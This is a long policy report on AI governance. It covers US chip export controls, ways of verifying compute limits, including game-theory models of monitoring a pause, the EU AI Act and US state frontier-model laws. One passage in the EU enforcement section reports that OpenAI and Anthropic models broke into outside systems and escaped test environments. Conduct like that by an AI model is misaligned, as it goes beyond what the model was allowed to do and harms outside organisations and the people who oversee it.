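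The lag in models is much smaller. In January 2026 the same institute compared Chinese and American models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since 2023 Chinese developers had taken an average of seven months to match each American advance, with a range of four to fourteen.

These findings are compatible. A country needs only a small part of its chips to train its single best model, and following takes fewer resources than leading, since developers can copy published methods and learn from a rival's outputs. A shortage will sooner limit how many developers can train large models at once, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. Critics who judge the controls by the best Chinese model are therefore measuring them where their effect should be weakest. Supporters have a harder problem, because if the danger comes from what the most capable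 model can do, a seven-month lead is a small result for four years of controls.

### Controls that Washington withdrew

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. In May, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, as part of the rule on overseas data centres (Morrison Foerster).

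US policy on chip sales to China changed direction repeatedly. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. By then smugglers had done a lot of business, and Beijing soon restricted H20 imports to favour Chinese suppliers. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the far stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Eleven months later his administration was restricting what Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as still divided between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls.

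The diffusion rule was not shown to be unworkable, because the government chose to abandon it before anyone had to obey it. Whether companies would have complied, and whether the rule would have kept chips from China, remains untested. Its failure does support the claim that Washington would not stand by a worldwide system once chipmakers and allies objected. That political obstacle proved less permanent than it looked in 2025, since the five extra countries and the worldwide reach of the new rule revive part of the old idea.

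The reversals also make it harder to judge how well the controls work, because some of the compute that critics cite as proof of leaks was sold with the US government's permission. The H20s that China bought legally provided about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for smuggled chips.

### Stopping China or slowing it

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
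|---|---|---|---|
| Allies will not join | No single speaker | Adoption | Failed |
| The Netherlands will not copy the American rules one for one | Schreinemacher, November 2022 | Adoption | Held |
| Without allies the controls are unlikely to succeed in the long run | The Diplomat, December 2022 | Effect | Untested, since the allies joined |
| Smugglers can move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year | CNAS, October 2023 | Compliance | Probably too low |
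| Smuggling and renting will make the controls meaningless | No single speaker | Effect | Failed so far, if "meaningless" means no effect |
| China will develop its own chipmaking machines | Wennink, January 2023 | Effect | Still open |
| China will just build its own chips | Huang, May 2023 | Effect | Still open |
| Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale | IFP | Effect (comparison group) | Depends on what counts as scale |

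Claims about the controls' effect are hard to settle, partly because people disagree about what the controls were for. They have not stopped China from building advanced AI, but officials rarely promised that they would. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described slowing a rival down when he said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The November 2026 rule has a similar aim. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), it is meant to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips.

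By that standard the controls have probably worked, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying at roughly that rate, it would now have perhaps twice its estimated share of the world's AI compute. The comparison is crude because American companies have since spent so much on data centres that China's share might have fallen anyway.

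Wennink and Huang would answer that the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to replace foreign suppliers permanently, and they may turn out to be right. The Chinese government was paying for that effort long before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuitry that year to make up for its older machines.

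## Verifying limits on computing power

Export controls restrict who may buy AI chips. A treaty limiting the size of the models anyone may train would also need a way to check how owners use their chips. A common objection is that nobody can do this because AI is software. An inspector can count missiles, but a model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and hide on a disk.

Training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Chips can't be copied the way finished models can, so most verification proposals track the hardware.

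### The objections to tracking chips

The unqualified claim that nobody can verify limits on AI has no obvious source. The National Security Commission on AI came close in March 2021, when it called arms control for AI weapons technically unverifiable, but that judgment was about weapons and the technology of the time. Later objections are about the tracking of chips and come mainly from the chip industry.

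The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by locating them or by checking inventories. Some legislators also wanted a way to disable smuggled chips remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia opposed this, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). Its objection was that remote shutdown is dangerous, not that finding a chip is impossible.

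Four months later, Nvidia had its own location software. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) described a service that let data-centre customers track their chips, and Nvidia called it "opt-in" on its blog. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

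Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the evidence is Foster's word. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Bloomberg's reporters called the announcement a shift from Nvidia's opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push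 aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

The industry association's wording is too hedged to score as right or wrong, since something "potentially infeasible" may turn out to be feasible. It was still an odd claim to make three months after one of the association's best-known members had launched a version of the technology. The bill as drafted would also allow facility inspections or company statements in place of location signals, neither of which requires new technology.

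The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for it and two related bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and Scott's was the last approval they needed. The two related bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. At a Senate hearing, also on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers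 with Nvidia chips into China.

### From declaring chips to auditing training runs

Tracking exports is easier than verifying a treaty, because treaty verification has to work even if a government tries to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods with such a government in mind. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted, so they have good reason to hope that verification works.

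Each country would first declare its AI chips and where they are, and the other side would compare the list with what it knows about production and sales. So few companies make advanced chips that large gaps should show up. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, since it needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

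Next, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million went to permitted work, they only have to account for what someone could do with the other 200,000.

Inspectors could confirm the permitted work by re-running a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. That requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Answers to users' questions are small enough to get through, but chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange far more data. Another design puts a secure processor beside each chip to take snapshots of its memory, which inspectors can compare with the declared job.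 The processor's casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

These methods are at different stages. Location software is already a product, and so are the secure areas on Nvidia's chips that can help prove which model is running, although those areas may not withstand a determined government. The limits on data flow are still a proposal, but they would need only minor changes to existing technology. The secure processor is also a proposal, though Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The shared data centre is the furthest from being ready. Scher and Thiergart concluded that verifying many agreements was "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But they also concluded that most of the methods needed years of research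 first.

### Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

To locate a chip remotely, a trusted server sends it a message. The chip signs the message with a secret key that identifies it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal is faster. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,500 km away. (Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the vacuum figure, because no owner can beat it.)

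Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for use in Singapore. The nearest Chinese city, on the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a signal takes at least 13 milliseconds to travel there and back. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in any Chinese city. A slow reply proves very little, since network congestion can also delay a reply. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location further.

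The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed one up. The obvious way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer in Singapore, which then replies in place of the chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key to be the main security problem.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists other limits. Georgetown University researchers say the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass the test. Nvidia's tool combines signal delays with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce signed reports, which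 excludes the older H100.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia has announced no deadline for its customers to comply. A smuggler is unlikely to install the software, but missing reports can still help if Nvidia knows which customer bought the chips.

### A draft agreement with thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses these methods in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000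 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. Far more capable models have appeared since. People could keep using existing AI models, so the ease of copying them is a smaller problem for this treaty than the objection about software suggests.

The two limits fit together. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Sixteen of them would reach the monitoring threshold in a week but take two years to reach the banned level. At the same speed, the 200,000 unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would supply about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A site with a gap that size every month could pass the banned level in its second month, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps over time.

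Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if it came into force today. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that advances in AI could make the rules less effective.

### Small clusters, hidden sites and better algorithms

A government could split a banned training run between many small sites. If a hundred clusters of 16 H100s worked together without losing any time to slow connections, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors may therefore have to monitor quite small data centres. In practice, slow connections would waste some of the computing power, and each extra site would add employees who might reveal the run. The survey rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective.

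Hiding a single larger site may be simpler. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that data centres for powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are easy to follow on satellite images (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). That is a good argument about the largest sites, but 5,000 H100s need only about 7 megawatts including cooling, about as much as a factory might use. In eight months they could perform a hundred times as much computation as the draft treaty's limit. Scher and Thiergart don't expect to find secret data centres reliably, so they would track the chips from manufacture onwards.

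Tracking new chips does not find the ones already sold. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Running 1% of those together could exceed the draft's limit in under two days. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, electricity records, surprise inspections and informants to find existing chips. I doubt these methods would find every chip. A hidden stock becomes less important as its chips fail, if nobody can replace them.

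Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Matthew Barnett cited an estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. At that rate, after three years a run at the legal limit would produce what once took sixteen times as much compute. Governments can lower the threshold, but eventually it would cover ordinary research computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The original objection is strongest here because algorithms are ideas, which inspectors cannot count. But researchers usually need chips to find out whether an idea works, which partly answers the objection.

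### How growing compute shortens a pause

Even without better algorithms, a pause gets harder to police if the world keeps adding chips. Suppose a country that secretly resumed training would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader using today's compute. If compute doubles every year and research speeds up in proportion, the same country would need only 3 months after two years of pause. The leader would have nine fewer months to notice and respond, even though nobody had cheated during those two years and the gap between the models was unchanged.

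*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this more fully. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, which advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. At first, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This is a slower fall than in the simple example, mainly because more compute does not speed up copying.

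Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it is not caught in time. If it is caught, the other country restarts and the cheater's payoff drops to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Monitoring at that level can therefore deter cheating even though it would fail to catch about two-thirds of attempts in time.

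As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of finding a violation in time, and faster monitoring costs more. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation costs each country 1.5. That equals everything the country gains by pausing instead of racing, so neither country would pay for faster monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average detection time that deters cheating | Would both countries pay? |
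|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Agreement is harder between rivals with equal compute, because a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

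For comparison, in a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Gan's dates are not predictions of how long such a pause would last, because the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing looks so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating.

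The shrinking catch-up time depends less on those invented numbers, but it depends on compute continuing to grow, which Gan assumes. A treaty could slow that growth by limiting chip production, and the pause would then be easier to police for longer.

### Scoring "at all" and "for long"

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify limits on AI at all | No single speaker | Compliance | Failed in part |
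| Nobody can verify limits on AI for long | No single speaker | Compliance | Still open |
| Chip tracking is potentially infeasible | Semiconductor Industry Association, March 2026 | Compliance | Too hedged to score |
| Monitoring could become impossible within a few years | Miotti, June 2026 | Compliance | Too hedged to score |
| Verifying many agreements is likely feasible, even very soon | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Compliance (comparison group) | Untested |

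The first claim is wrong that nobody can check the hardware, since Nvidia sells chips that can report their location and inspectors could already count them. The claim has not been disproved for training limits, because no government has yet verified such a limit against a rival that was trying to cheat.

The second claim is much more plausible, and people who want an agreement largely accept it. Both Miotti and Scher et al. warn that monitoring could later fail if compute requirements fall or chips spread more widely, and they conclude that governments should act soon. A sceptic can use the same evidence to argue that a pause lasting decades would fail, but that argument is weaker against a pause of a year or two, especially if, as Gan suggests, it has a scheduled end and inspections that become stricter as compute grows.

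## The European Union's AI Act

European law already contains a compute threshold, ten times higher than the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A developer who crosses it may keep training but takes on extra duties.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law on the uses of AI, and most of it still is. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, also called foundation models. The talks deadlocked over these models in 2023.

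### The revolt of November 2023

Eight days after the talks broke down on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy set out their objections in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card describing what its model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and did not correct the problem. The governments also rejected a two-tier system with heavier duties for some models.

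France, Germany and Italy argued that binding rules were unwise, not that they were impossible. But they needed only one ally to block the law. In the Council, four or more governments can block a law if they represent over 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%.

On 21 November, the German news service Table.Media wrote in *AI Act* (2023) that it was "foreseeable that there will be no qualified majority" in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models. This is the clearest impossibility claim from the episode, and it was reasonable given the Council's voting arithmetic.

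Two other observers were more careful and ruled nothing out. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that a graduated compromise seemed to be receding "for the time being". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned on 27 November that the three governments' U-turn "could jeopardize the entire AI Act". Even Kai Zenner, who had been gloomy on the day of the walkout, put the odds of passage before the 2024 European elections at 50-50 by the following Wednesday.

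Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's team, was at the same conference and told the IAPP, "I'm convinced we'll find a way." His forecast belongs in the comparison group. He had an obvious reason to sound confident, but he also knew what Parliament was willing to trade.

### How the compromise worked

The final round of talks began on 6 December and took more than 37 hours. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models in the first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe, which judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

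Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, secure the model against intruders and report its energy use.

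The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach that total in about twelve days.

France, Germany and Italy lost on the two main points, since the duties are binding and there are two tiers. They got some of what they wanted on the others. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the practical detail to a code of practice, which partly addresses the complaint about untested norms. The threshold was also high enough in 2023 that probably only a few models, most of them American, had crossed it. The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later, which is close to the sanction-free start the three countries had requested.

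All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and Parliament approved it in March. Table.Media's forecast proved wrong within three months, as did the narrower claim that the EU might pass an AI Act but would not bind the makers of foundation models.

### Who signed the code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the planned date of 2 May. Companies then had about three weeks before the duties began.

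The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to find another way to show it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

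Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave the first count of about 26 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a French and a German company of the kind the revolt was meant to protect, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

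*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) now lists 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are still not on the list.

### The first test of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Article 101, which sets out these fines, also allows them for withholding information or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

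In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins by their models, which the companies had disclosed over the summer. It asked for details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

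Both companies answered, which is some evidence of compliance. It is harder to say whether they broke the law, because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The timing may also be a problem, because OpenAI's breach came before the Commission had its new powers, though well after the duties began.

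If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the Act, like China's rules on generative AI, exempts models that a company keeps in its own laboratory. That gap would matter a lot, because a model that can hack its way out of a test is dangerous before anyone sells it.

### The delay that the Commission had ruled out

In early July 2025, a group of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing a large part of the law.

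Parliament adopted the proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. It entered into force as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 27 July, six days before the first deadline it moved.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
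| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. This administrative obstacle was already visible when Regnier ruled out a pause, since the standards were late and the Commission had just extended the deadline.

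Regnier was speaking for the European Commission, which has the sole right to propose EU laws, so his promise about its conduct should have been easier to get right than a forecast about 27 governments. The promise lasted four and a half months. The rules for AI models stayed on schedule, but the promise still fails because he had ruled out any pause.

The omnibus tightened some parts of the Act and loosened others. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. However, it moves machinery out of the Act's main rules and into a separate law, and it softens the duty to ensure that staff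 understand AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) advised companies against treating the changes as a broad pause.

### Whether compute measures risk

The most substantial early doubt about the model rules was technical. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* warned that gains in efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute threshold, and that the Commission lacked the resources to do much else.

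Efficiency matters because, at the pace of algorithmic progress that Barnett cited, matching a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in December 2023 would take only about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers, so the small one gains much of the large one's ability with less computation. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill while increasing total computation only modestly.

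A fixed threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek's R1, released a month before the warning, was among the best reasoning models of its day, yet its training took less than half the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold can also cover mediocre models, since a developer may use that much computation without producing a good one.

The Act's drafters expected this. Its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on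 its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

The training compute threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The Commission can update the threshold without a new law, but Parliament and the Council then have three months to object.

A decent case can be made for keeping a compute threshold anyway. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. A crude rule that identifies most of the models worth examining is useful if officials then examine them and check below the threshold as well. That requires staff and expertise, which were the other subject of LexisNexis's complaint.

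### Whether the sceptics were half right

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No qualified majority for rules on foundation models | Table.Media, November 2023 | Adoption | Failed |
| The U-turn could jeopardise the whole Act | Taylor Wessing, November 2023 | Adoption | Too hedged to score |
| "We'll find a way" | Tudorache, November 2023 | Adoption (comparison group) | Held |
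| There will be no pause in applying the Act | European Commission, July 2025 | Adoption (comparison group) | Failed |
| The Commission cannot enforce the model rules | No single speaker | Compliance | Still open |
| Technical progress will undermine the compute threshold | LexisNexis, February 2025 | Effect | Still open, with some evidence for it |

The EU has adopted its rules. On compliance, most leading Western developers signed the code, and the two companies under scrutiny replied to the Commission. By early December, however, the Commission had fined nobody under the model rules, and no company had fought it in court. The evidence on the rules' effect is thinner and not very encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code's safety chapter about a year before they disclosed that their models had attacked outsiders, though the code may have prevented worse incidents.

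The EU passed the Act and then postponed much of it. The high-risk rules were central to the original proposal, and none of their main duties apply yet. The details of the rules for AI models are in a voluntary code. A 2023 prediction that the EU would not put the whole Act into practice on time would have been right.

The delay doesn't bear out the sceptics of November 2023, who expected the rules on foundation models to be dropped. Those rules took effect on schedule. The delayed rules were about applications of AI, which France, Germany and Italy had said the law should regulate instead.

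Some critics of the delay think the Act has a deeper problem. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who believes it overregulates high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Progress on the standards is the main thing to watch. By October 2026, with fourteen months left before the new deadline, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

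## American laws on the most capable models

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act and no general law on frontier models, so the binding American rules come from individual states. The first big attempt to write such rules ended in a veto.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. In August Wiener narrowed it on the industry's advice, dropping a planned state office for frontier models. The amended bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Maria Bustamante in the legal newsletter IRIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

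### Predictions after the veto

Newsom complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large models. He also argued that it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. But he promised to keep working with the legislature on the subject.

The forum post *SB 1047 gets vetoed* made the gloomiest forecast. It said that "there might not be another try", because bills that are reintroduced until they pass have a dedicated and influential interest group behind them, and AI safety had no such group. It added, "There won't be any mimicry", meaning that other legislatures would not copy the bill unless the same people and organisations drove the effort.

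Linklaters' *A delicate balance* was more hopeful. It called a legislative override of the veto "highly unlikely" but said a reformed bill "could very well" reach the governor and fare better. The day after the veto, Wiener said, "We are going to get the job done," but declined to say whether he would reintroduce the bill (Bloomberg, *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue ‘Not Going Away’*, 2024).

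Many of the bill's supporters blamed the tech industry's money and influence for the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed it to an industry pressure campaign, and Anthony Aguirre (2024), who runs the Future of Life Institute, described "furious lobbying". Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, saw proof of the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Scott Wiener's office). The broadcaster KQED called the veto "another win" for big tech companies because two other sweeping AI bills had failed the month before.

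These speakers were all explaining a defeat. Many readers would have concluded that the industry would block every future bill, so that claim is worth scoring even though none of the speakers made it.

### What California and New York gave up

California's *SB 1047* covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train, along with expensive adaptations of them. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers.

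In 2025 Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53. It kept the compute threshold but put its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold. The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

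New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), said California had shown that safeguards were "both necessary and possible". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, and lawmakers rewrote it in 2026 to closely match California's law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws and traces what lawmakers removed before passing them. The most contested provision was a requirement for outside audits. Legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act also required outside audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement because of fierce opposition.

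| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties for companies that rent out compute | Yes | No | No | No |
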